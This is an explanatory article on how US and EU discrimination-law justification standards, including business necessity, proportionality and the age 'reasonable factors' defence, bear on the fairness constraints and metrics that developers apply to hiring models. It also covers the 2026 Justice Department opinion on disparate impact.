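# How legal justification standards shape the fairness constraints AI developers adopt

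## What does it mean to justify a disparity, and how is one measured?

Discrimination law limits the role that protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age and disability, may play in decisions about jobs, credit and other goods. It also covers rules that do not mention these characteristics. For example, a police force that accepts only recruits taller than 1.70 metres excludes far more women than men. In both the United States and the European Union, such a rule can be unlawful unless the force can justify it. The justification standard is what the force would have to show, and it varies with the characteristic and the jurisdiction.

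Many employers and lenders now use statistical models to score or filter applicants based on patterns in past data. A model's developer can measure how its results differ between groups and train it to keep the difference below some limit, which computer scientists call a fairness constraint. Discrimination law governs the decisions made by the deployer, meaning the employer or lender that uses the model. Lawyers and computer scientists use different terms for the resulting disparities, and a justification standard can shape a fairness constraint only where those terms correspond.

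### The legal terms

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US federal statute on employment discrimination and covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court distinguished two kinds of violation. In disparate treatment, the employer "simply treats some people less favorably than others" because of a protected characteristic. The claimant must prove a discriminatory motive, although a court can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment alone. Disparate impact involves practices that are neutral on their face but fall more harshly on one group and cannot be justified by business necessity. It requires no proof of motive, and the same facts can support both claims.

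The distinction matters because Title VII, as codified in the U.S. Code, rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination but allows it for disparate impact. The opening summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) sets out the steps in a disparate-impact claim. The claimant first shows that a practice disproportionately affects a group. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning an available practice that would meet the employer's legitimate needs with a smaller disparity.

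The nearest EU terms are direct and indirect discrimination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of that origin. Indirect discrimination is applying an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put people of a given origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it is objectively justified. To be justified, it must pass a proportionality test, which requires it to serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other directives extend the scheme to sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, though fewer characteristics are protected outside employment.

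The American and European pairs do not match exactly. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, point out that direct discrimination requires no discriminatory intent and so covers more cases than disparate treatment does. It can cover a decision that never mentions the protected characteristic, if the criterion used is inseparable from that characteristic. For example, the EU's Court of Justice has held that refusing to hire someone because of pregnancy is direct discrimination on grounds of sex. In the height rule case, by contrast, the Court found indirect discrimination.

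Legal arguments nonetheless follow a similar order in the US and the EU, moving from a disparity to its justification and then to a search for alternatives. In an EU case, the claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the directive then puts the burden of proof on the respondent. National rules may allow statistics as evidence but need not require them. The search for alternatives is part of the proportionality test, since a practice is hardly necessary if a less discriminatory one would achieve the same aim.

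US federal agencies have recently moved away from disparate impact. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the Education Department will no longer treat school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a proposal by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring. These decisions concern enforcement and guidance, and agencies cannot repeal the disparate impact provisions of Title VII, which Congress enacted.

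### Measuring a disparity

For example, a hiring model might screen 500 applicants from a protected group and 1,000 from a comparison group for a job that requires a licence. The model gives the licence heavy weight but does not treat it as essential.

| | Comparison group: passed | Protected group: passed |
|---|---|---|
| Licence holders | 360 of 600 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| No licence | 40 of 400 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
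| All applicants | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |

To compare the metrics, let G be an applicant's group and Ŷ the model's decision, with Ŷ = 1 for a pass. Let Y be the outcome the model is meant to predict, with Y = 1 for someone who would do the job well. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) is the proportion of group g that passes.

The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group:

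Impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = protected) ÷ P(Ŷ = 1 | G = comparison) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

This falls below 0.8, the level at which the American four-fifths rule treats a ratio as evidence of adverse impact. Demographic parity is the stricter condition that all the selection rates be equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = P(Ŷ = 1) for every group g

It corresponds to an impact ratio of 1. Developers often express a departure from it as a difference, here 10 percentage points.

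Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeated two objections to demographic parity from earlier work. A model can satisfy it by choosing qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match, and this may happen without any design when the training data contain few members of one group. The condition also excludes a perfectly accurate model whenever Y is more common in one group. They proposed equalized odds instead:

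P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pass rate among people who would do the job well, and the same pass rate among people who would not. A model that perfectly predicts who would do the job well always meets this condition. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that applies only to people who would do the job well. Checking either condition requires knowing how applicants would perform, and an employer rarely learns this about the people it turned away.

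Calibration concerns the meaning of a score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines a score S as well calibrated if, at every value s, it reflects the same likelihood of the outcome in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 1)

If seven in ten comparison applicants with a given score would do the job well, so would seven in ten protected applicants with that score. A related condition, predictive parity, applies only to people above the cutoff and requires that the same proportion in each group have Y = 1.

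None of these metrics makes any use of the licence. Conditional demographic disparity does. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, took it from earlier computer science and recommended it as baseline evidence for European courts. It compares the protected group's share of the accepted with its share of the rejected, among people who are alike on some set of factors R:

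A_R = protected people accepted with factors R ÷ all people accepted with factors R

D_R = protected people rejected with factors R ÷ all people rejected with factors R

There is a disparity where D_R is greater than A_R. Before licences are taken into account, protected applicants in the example make up 27% of those who passed (150 of 550) and 37% of those who failed (350 of 950). They make up 25% of both those who passed and those who failed among licence holders, and 43% of each among people without a licence. The disparity disappears once licence status is held constant, because it arises entirely from the different rates at which the groups hold licences, 60% in the comparison group and 40% in the protected group. The legal question is therefore whether the employer can justify the licence requirement.

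Wachter and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they reanalysed graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, using a published subset covering six departments. Women were 32% of the admitted and 46% of the rejected, which looks like a clear disadvantage. But women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In an average across departments, weighted by number of applicants, women were 42% of the admitted and 40% of the rejected, a small difference in their favour.

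### Why the metrics conflict

Several of these conditions cannot hold together when the groups have different base rates, that is, different proportions of people with Y = 1. Chouldechova's proof rests on one identity. Write p for a group's base rate, FPR for its false positive rate (the proportion of people with Y = 0 whom the model selects), FNR for its false negative rate (the proportion with Y = 1 whom it misses), and PPV for the proportion of those selected who have Y = 1. In a group of N people there are Np(1 − FNR) correct selections and N(1 − p)FPR mistaken ones. The ratio of mistaken to correct selections must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives:

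FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ. Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. In her data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV were 60% and FNR 35% in both groups, the identity would give false positive rates of about 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. No adjustment could remove that gap while keeping PPV and FNR equal across the groups.

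Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores. Their conditions were calibration within each group and equal average scores across groups, both among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and can approximately meet them only in situations close to one of those exceptions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) notes, however, that the conflict concerns a single output, and instead applies calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the decisions based on them.

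A base rate is also only as reliable as the records used to calculate it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the conflict with a simulated population of 20,000, with base rates of 50% and 30% and a score that is calibrated by construction. It notes that arrest data show this kind of gap between more and less heavily policed communities. In hiring, Y usually comes from past appointments or managers' ratings, and a difference in those may not reflect a difference in ability.

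### A fairness constraint as an optimisation problem

In ordinary training the developer looks for the model h with the lowest error, err(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y), where X is the information about each applicant. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, add a condition:

minimise err(h) subject to M μ(h) ≤ c

Here μ(h) is a list of rates, such as each group's selection rate and the overall one. The matrix M turns these rates into differences, and c lists the limits on those differences. For demographic parity, the condition amounts to |P(h(X) = 1 | G = g) − P(h(X) = 1)| ≤ c for every group. At c = 0 the selection rates must be identical, and a larger c allows a larger gap. Equalized odds fits the same form, with the rates taken separately among people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0. So does a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, which rearranges to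 0.8 × P(h(X) = 1 | comparison) − P(h(X) = 1 | protected) ≤ 0. Calibration and predictive parity do not fit, because they depend on rates among people the model has scored or selected.

To solve the problem, Agarwal and colleagues attach a penalty to each constraint and proceed in rounds. In each round, a standard training algorithm finds the model with the lowest total of errors and penalties. The penalties then rise for the constraints that this model violates. The rounds continue until changing the model could not lower the total much and changing the penalties could not raise it much. The result is a random mixture of the models from these rounds.

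The limit c is an input to the procedure. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-reduction methods, describes a version in the software toolkit AIF360 where the developer supplies the limit as a "difference bound". The gap between two groups can reach twice the bound, because one group's rate can be above the overall rate by the full bound while the other's is below it by the same amount. A developer who enters 0.05 to limit the gap to five percentage points may therefore get a gap as large as ten.

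### What the law might settle

Before the optimisation can run, someone has to decide which groups to compare, which factors to hold constant, how large a disparity to allow and how much accuracy to give up. The algorithm does not make these decisions, and they are the ones a legal standard could shape.

Whether a disparity is found depends on how the groups are compared and at which stage of the process. Wachter and colleagues describe a test, implicit in some European judgments, that finds a problem only if the protected group forms a majority of the disadvantaged. They imagine a company with 100 white and 10 black employees that takes a decision against all 10 black employees. Under this test, the company could escape suspicion by treating 10 white employees the same way, whereas equal rates would require it to disadvantage all 100. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer used an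 examination that had a disparate impact on black candidates but ended up promoting them at a higher rate than white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the final result did not defeat the claim. A developer who checks only final selections could therefore miss a disparity that a court would examine.

Holding a factor constant amounts to treating it as legitimate. In the licence example, this choice determines the whole result, and the two ways of measuring conflict. Demographic parity, with the comparison group unchanged, would require the model to pass 200 protected applicants instead of 150. If the extra 50 were all licence holders, 85% of protected holders would pass against 60% of comparison holders, creating a gap among licence holders where there was none. The model can equalise the rates overall, among holders and among non-holders only by passing people with and without a licence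 at the same rate, in which case a licence no longer improves an applicant's chances.

European law sets no numerical threshold for the size of a disparity. Weerts and colleagues cite a 1999 case about a rule that gave compensation for dismissal only to people with two years in the job. Some 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, an impact ratio of 0.89, and the Court of Justice thought this did not appear to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women could meet it. Wachter and colleagues observe that statistical significance is a poor substitute for a threshold, because even a trivial difference will be significant in a system that handles millions of people. They want courts to set the limits case by case and warn that otherwise developers will set them by default, which is a real risk with a method that needs a value for c before it can run.

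Justification bears most directly on the formula through accuracy. The alternative practice in a Title VII case must serve the employer's legitimate needs, and the means in an EU case must be necessary to the aim, but neither text specifies how much extra error an employer must accept. The error figure may also be misleading. Weerts and colleagues discuss an experimental Amazon recruitment model that marked down CVs with signs that the applicant was a woman, after the company had hired mostly men for technical roles. They suggest that a court might accept such a model's accuracy on test data as a justification, although accuracy in reproducing biased hiring decisions is weak evidence that the model finds good employees. For the licence, the evidence would be how much worse the model predicts good work when it ignores the licence, and the justification standard would determine whether the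 employer must accept that loss of accuracy.

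## What must a US employer prove to defend a racial disparity?

Under Title VII, an employer defending a racial disparity must prove that the practice causing it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress added those words in 1991 without defining them, and courts have disagreed about how strict the standard is. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel proposed an especially lenient reading in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The stricter the reading, the more evidence an employer needs before it can rely on a model that rejects more applicants of one race than of another.

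### From *Griggs* to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court read disparate impact into Title VII, which did not originally mention it. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required new employees outside its lowest-paid department to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of black men in North Carolina had finished high school, an impact ratio of 0.35. Employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs well without one. The lower courts found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement had a significant relationship to job performance. The Court put the burden of showing such a relationship on the employer.

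In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that a paper mill had offered to defend its employment tests. A psychologist hired shortly before trial had compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The supervisors had ranked people without any clear standard of good work, and the scores correlated with the rankings for some jobs but not others. Most of the employees in the study were also experienced and white, whereas the mill gave the tests to new applicants, many of them black. Many hiring models have similar weaknesses, because their developers train them on managers' ratings and test them on people the employer has already hired.

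*Albemarle* added that even if a test is job related, the claimant can show that another test would serve the employer's legitimate interests without a similar racial effect. The Court treated such a showing as evidence that the employer was using its test as a pretext for discrimination.

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made racial disparities easier for employers to defend. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled jobs and white workers held most of the better ones. The Court held that this contrast did not by itself prove the claimants' case, and that they had to identify the specific practice that caused it. The employer now had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the claimants had to persuade the court that the justification failed. This change matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the side with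 the burden of persuasion then loses.

Congress reversed that second change in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The employer must prove the justification, because the Act defines "demonstrates" to include the burden of persuasion. The claimant must prove the disparate impact and any less discriminatory alternative. Congress kept the requirement that the claimant identify a specific practice, but the court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A claimant who cannot tell which of a model's thousands of inputs produced a disparity may be able to use this exception to challenge the model as a whole.

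### How strict is business necessity?

The 1991 Act's stated purpose is to codify the concepts of business necessity and job relatedness from *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Those decisions differ on how strong an employer's justification must be. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama required its prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of women and fewer than 1% of men. The state argued that the job required strength, but the Court replied that the state could test strength directly, and wrote that a discriminatory practice must be necessary to safe and efficient job performance. Two years later, in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), the Court suggested that a ban on employing methadone users was lawful because it significantly served the employer's goals of safety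 and efficiency, even though those goals did not require excluding every user.

The disagreement continues in the lower courts. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit gave the strictest well-known reading in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999). Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In its 1991, 1993 and 1996 tests, an average of 12% of the women passed, compared with almost 60% of the men. The trial court had accepted that fitter officers are better officers. The appeals court thought this could not justify a cutoff because it would support any cutoff. It held that the authority had to show that 12 minutes measured the minimum fitness needed to do the job successfully.

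The authority met that standard in a second appeal in 2002, when the court relied on evidence that people who passed the run succeeded at 70% to 90% of a set of job tasks, while people who failed it succeeded at 5% to 20%. A strict reading therefore allows tests with large disparities but requires evidence for the cutoff as well as the test. If a model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and rejects everyone below 70, the employer would have to explain why it chose 70.

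The Seventh Circuit required less in *Bew v. City of Chicago* (2001), which upheld an exam for probationary police officers. The court read *Griggs* as treating job relatedness and business necessity as one standard. Under that reading, an employer that shows a test is related to job performance does not have to prove necessity separately.

### The Uniform Guidelines

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines, which set out in more detail what employers must prove. The Guidelines classify any selection procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Their section on scope excludes duties under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the disability provisions of the Rehabilitation Act. A developer who applies the four-fifths rule to age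 groups is therefore using it for a purpose the Guidelines don't cover.

Under the Guidelines, a difference in selection rates that satisfies the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A difference that violates the rule might not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

Courts often use statistical significance instead. The usual calculation divides the gap between two selection rates by the gap's standard deviation, a measure of how far it would typically vary by chance if both groups had the same underlying rate:

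z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court indicated that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance an unlikely explanation. In the licence example, where 400 of 1,000 comparison applicants and 150 of 500 protected applicants passed, z is 3.8.

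The two tests can disagree because z depends on the number of applicants and the impact ratio does not:

| Applicants passed | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 and 150 of 500 | 0.75 | 3.8 |
| 40 of 100 and 15 of 50 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 40,000 of 100,000 and 39,000 of 100,000 | 0.975 | 4.6 |

A small employer can fail the four-fifths rule by chance, while a large hiring platform can easily pass it with a disparity that chance almost certainly did not cause. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), nearly all police officers of either race passed a drug test, and the impact ratio was well above 0.8. The First Circuit still found that the black officers had established a disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant. Keeping a model's impact ratio above 0.8 therefore does not protect an employer from a claim based on statistical significance.

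When a selection procedure has an adverse impact, the Guidelines recognise three kinds of validity study. A criterion-related study uses data to show that the procedure predicts, or correlates significantly with, important elements of work behaviour. A content study shows that the procedure is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study shows that the procedure measures a characteristic, such as leadership, that other evidence has shown to be important for the job.

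A model trained to predict performance would usually need criterion-related evidence of validity. The Guidelines generally require a relationship that is significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. With a large dataset, even a model that predicts performance poorly can easily meet this standard, so the Guidelines provide for close review of a procedure with a low correlation, a large sample and a large adverse impact. In effect, a larger disparity requires stronger evidence. The Guidelines also rule out content validity for procedures said to measure traits such as intelligence, personality or judgment, so a vendor whose model infers personality from video interviews could not rely on the interview questions' resemblance to the job.

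A validation study must also include a search for alternatives. If two procedures serve the employer's interests and are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with the smaller adverse impact. The employer therefore has to do this search before any lawsuit, while the statute leaves it to the claimant. Developers can now do this search by training many models on the same data.

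### The Justice Department's opinion

In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the US executive branch, whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. On 9 June, the office answered that they were not.

The Office started with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which prevents the government from discriminating by race and from pushing private employers to do so. It observed that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another. If an employer can be liable for the effect alone, its safest course is to adjust its decisions until the racial numbers look right. The Office pointed to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. It concluded that the EEOC's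 approach pressures employers into intentional discrimination.

The Office did not ask for the statute to be struck down. Following the principle that one should interpret a law so as to avoid constitutional problems, it read Title VII as reaching only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Its main model was *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court adopted a similar reading of the Voting Rights Act. It also relied on a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Court warned that disparate impact liability without adequate safeguards could lead to racial quotas. From these cases the Office derived a limit for each step of a Title VII claim:

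| Step | *Wards Cove* (1989) | 1991 Act | Office of Legal Counsel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Claimant proves that a specific practice caused the disparity | Same, unless the elements of the process cannot be separated | Claimant must allege facts showing the cause from the start, and later prove it |
| Justification | Employer produces evidence, and claimant must disprove the justification | Employer proves job relatedness and business necessity | Employer shows a rational link to a valid purpose, and common requirements count as job related unless shown otherwise |
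| Alternative | Claimant proves that it is equally effective, counting its cost | Claimant proves it under the law as it stood just before *Wards Cove* | Claimant proves that it is equally effective, and reasonable doubts about cost or effectiveness favour the employer |

The second limit would matter most to employers. The Office reads "necessity" to mean that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It presumes that aptitude tests, criminal background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job related, and would impose liability only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. The Justice Department said in its press release that businesses could use such tools without fear that different results between groups would alone violate Title VII.

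The Office reasons that refusing an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity suggests a discriminatory motive, whereas refusing a costlier or less effective one has an innocent explanation. Under this reasoning, an employer could reject an alternative model that substantially reduced the disparity but predicted performance slightly less well.

The Office also argued that the validation rules are more burdensome than the statute requires, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. It also objected that the Guidelines lead employers to measure racial disparities. The Guidelines require validation only where there is an adverse impact, but an employer often cannot know whether there is one until it checks, so the Office concluded that the rules inject race into the evaluation of nearly every employment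 practice. This objection covers measuring disparities, which is the first thing a developer does when testing a model for fairness. The opinion does not address age discrimination law.

### Objections to the opinion

Former officials quickly criticised the opinion. CBS News reported that former lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division disagreed with it, partly because the EEOC had relied on disparate impact for more than fifty years. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) lists Regan Rush, a former section chief in that division, among the critics. On 1 July a group of former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, called the opinion "legally flawed" and warned that it could mislead employers. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that the group made five arguments against the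 Justice Department's reasoning, including one about the statute's text and history.

The text creates difficulties for the Office. Congress passed the 1991 Act to put the burden of persuasion back on employers, but a presumption that common requirements are job related removes much of that burden. The National Law Review summarised the opinion as requiring the claimant to prove a practice unreasonable, which is close to the rule Congress rejected. The standard is also weaker than the one in *Wards Cove*, where the Court asked whether a practice served the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way" and rejected insubstantial justifications. It would be odd if a statute written to undo part of *Wards Cove* left employers with less to prove than *Wards Cove* did.

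*Griggs* is a further difficulty for the Office. Duke Power required a high school diploma and aptitude tests, and the Office presumes both kinds of requirement to be job related. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though it accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That account is plausible, but the Court's stated reason was that Congress had directed the law at the consequences of employment practices, not simply their motivation.

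The Office's position on alternatives has stronger support. The words "equally effective" do not appear in the statute, but the 1991 Act refers courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. By then, four justices had written in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that cost and other burdens matter in deciding whether an alternative is equally effective. Even the Guidelines cover only alternatives that are substantially equally valid. Justice Scalia raised the Office's constitutional concern earlier, in *Ricci*, where he predicted that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact law is consistent with equal protection. The Court has not yet decided that question.

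Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, defended the older approach with automated hiring tools in mind. She argued that these tools can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can adequately explain, and that Title VII's test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Her point is most persuasive for models that find correlations without a theory of the job. A developer can almost always suggest a plausible reason an input might relate to performance, so the Office's standard would rule out very few models. A validation study could show that the reason is wrong.

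### What has changed, and what has not

The opinion is part of a wider change in federal policy. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it US policy to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory. The Office of Legal Counsel issued a second opinion on 12 June. De Kervor and Levine, two lawyers critical of both opinions, report that it concludes the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate impact liability.

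Several agencies have since revised their rules. The OPM, which manages federal hiring, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations but still requires employment practices to be job related and based on sound job analysis. The rule took effect on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July. In October it voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records. The Office had criticised the EEOC for warning employers about background checks.

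The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines in two parts. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the agency listed rescission of the interpretive part, which contains the validation framework, as at the final stage, and projected that it would be published in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal to rescind the duty to keep records on selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity must first go through public comment. In October, Law360 reported that a proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. As of early December 2026, there was no report that the EEOC had published it, so the Guidelines appear to remain in force. The EEOC has said that its rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them.

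Title VII itself has not changed. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims (Zheliabovskii 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*), and judges do not have to accept the Office's reading. The Office cites *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) to argue that an agency's interpretation is permissible only if it is the best one, but the same decision leaves it to judges to determine which interpretation is best.

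The Supreme Court may soon say more about how statistics bear on discrimination. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Maryland. According to Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, the case depends on whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. The case does not concern Title VII, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests it could affect employment law.

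Employers would still need validation if they lost the Guidelines. Ogletree Deakins argues that the loss would remove an accepted method of proving business necessity but leave the liability in place, and that courts may keep using the same validation principles. Some states also enforce their own disparate impact rules or require bias audits of automated hiring tools. The firm therefore advises employers to keep their validation records and to continue analysing their workforce data under lawyers' direction, so that the results stay confidential.

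## How do US defences for age and disability differ from the one for race?

Under the Supreme Court's reading of the statutes, an employer can defend an age disparity more easily than a racial one. For age, the employer must prove that the factor behind the disparity was reasonable, but not that the business needed it, and a less discriminatory alternative does not defeat the defence. Disability law uses nearly the same words as Title VII, the statute that covers race: "job-related" and "consistent with business necessity". But it protects individuals as well as groups and adds a duty of reasonable accommodation. The same hiring model, with the same cutoff, could therefore be lawful under one statute and unlawful under another.

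### The reasonable factor defence for age

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over. Congress had left age out of Title VII and asked the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, to study age discrimination. In 1965 he reported little hostility towards older workers, but many arbitrary age limits and some general practices that worked against them. One example was requiring a high school diploma, as Duke Power did in *Griggs*. The ADEA copies Title VII's wording on practices that harm employees, but it permits such practices "where the differentiation is based on reasonable factors other than age".

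The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that workers can bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA. Jackson, Mississippi, had raised police pay to bring starting salaries up to the regional average. About 66% of officers under 40 received raises above 10%, compared with 45% of those over 40, an impact ratio of 0.68. The older officers still lost because they had not identified the specific part of the pay plan that caused the disparity, as *Wards Cove* requires. Congress relaxed the *Wards Cove* requirements for Title VII in 1991 but did not amend the ADEA.

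The officers would have lost in any case, because the city had set the raises by seniority and rank. The Court called those factors "unquestionably reasonable" for a city trying to match salaries elsewhere. It accepted that there may have been other reasonable ways to do this, but held that the reasonableness test, unlike business necessity, does not require considering them. The Court justified the looser standard because age affects people's capacity for some kinds of work more often than race does, and because intentional age discrimination has been less common than the kinds that Title VII covers. The capacity argument applies better to a physical test than to a model that gives lower scores to old qualifications.

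In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008, reproduced by FindLaw), the Court decided which side has to prove reasonableness. Knolls, a government contractor, had to cut about thirty jobs, so its managers scored 245 employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, and the company added points for years of service. Of the 31 people it laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. Among employees in that age group, 149 of 179 kept their jobs (83%), compared with 65 of 66 younger employees (98%). That gives an impact ratio of 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold, yet the workers' expert put the odds of such a result by chance at 1 in 1,260.

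The Court held that the employer must both produce evidence that the factor was reasonable and persuade the judge or jury that it was. It acknowledged that this would make cases harder and costlier to defend, but said employers should take that complaint to Congress. It also ruled out a separate business necessity test in age cases. The Court observed that once the employer has proved its factor was reasonable, a worker gains little by pointing to an alternative with a smaller disparity.

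Under *Meacham*, evidence that a model never received anyone's age would not answer an age impact claim. The court already assumes in such a case that the employer relied on something other than age, and the dispute is about whether that factor was reasonable to use.

### What counts as reasonable

The EEOC's old age regulation had required business necessity, which *Smith* rejected. The agency wrote a new one in 2012. Under 29 CFR 1625.7, which FindLaw gives in its January 2025 form, the employer must show that it reasonably designed the practice to serve a legitimate business purpose and administered it in a way that reasonably achieves that purpose. The benchmark is "a prudent employer mindful of its responsibilities under the ADEA". The regulation lists five considerations, none of which is essential or automatically sufficient:

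| Consideration in the regulation | How it might apply to a hiring model |
|---|---|
| How closely the factor relates to the employer's stated purpose | Whether the inputs and the score have a bearing on the job |
| Whether the employer defined the factor accurately, applied it fairly and gave managers guidance | Whether the score measures what its label suggests, and whether recruiters know how to use it |
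| How far the employer limited subjective judgments by supervisors, especially on traits that attract age stereotypes | Whether the training data include managers' ratings of traits such as flexibility |
| Whether the employer assessed the effect on older workers | Whether anyone compared the results by age |
| How much harm older workers suffered, and what the employer did to reduce it, given the burden of doing so | How many older people the model rejects, and what changes the employer tried |

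The EEOC's *Disparate Impact and Reasonable Factors Other Than Age* (2012), which announced the rule, describes this standard as stricter than the rational-basis test but looser than business necessity. Courts apply the rational-basis test to most legislation, and a government can pass it with "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The agency gives the example of a security company that requires guards to run half a mile in three minutes and do 35 push-ups. After finding that large percentages of older people and women fail, the company varies the requirements by age and sex, which excludes fewer of them and still produces capable guards.

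The company could defend the remaining age disparity without a validation study. To defend the remaining disparity between men and women, it would have to validate the test, and it could still lose if the women proved that it had refused a less discriminatory alternative.

An earlier EEOC draft listed the availability of other options as a factor. Some employers objected that this brought back the Title VII standard, so the agency removed it and confirmed that an employer does not have to search for the least discriminatory practice. But if a measure would noticeably reduce the harm and is readily apparent, ignoring it may still be "manifestly unreasonable". A developer who trains only one model is probably safe on this point, but one who has already trained a second model, equally accurate and much less harmful to older applicants, would find it harder to explain choosing the first.

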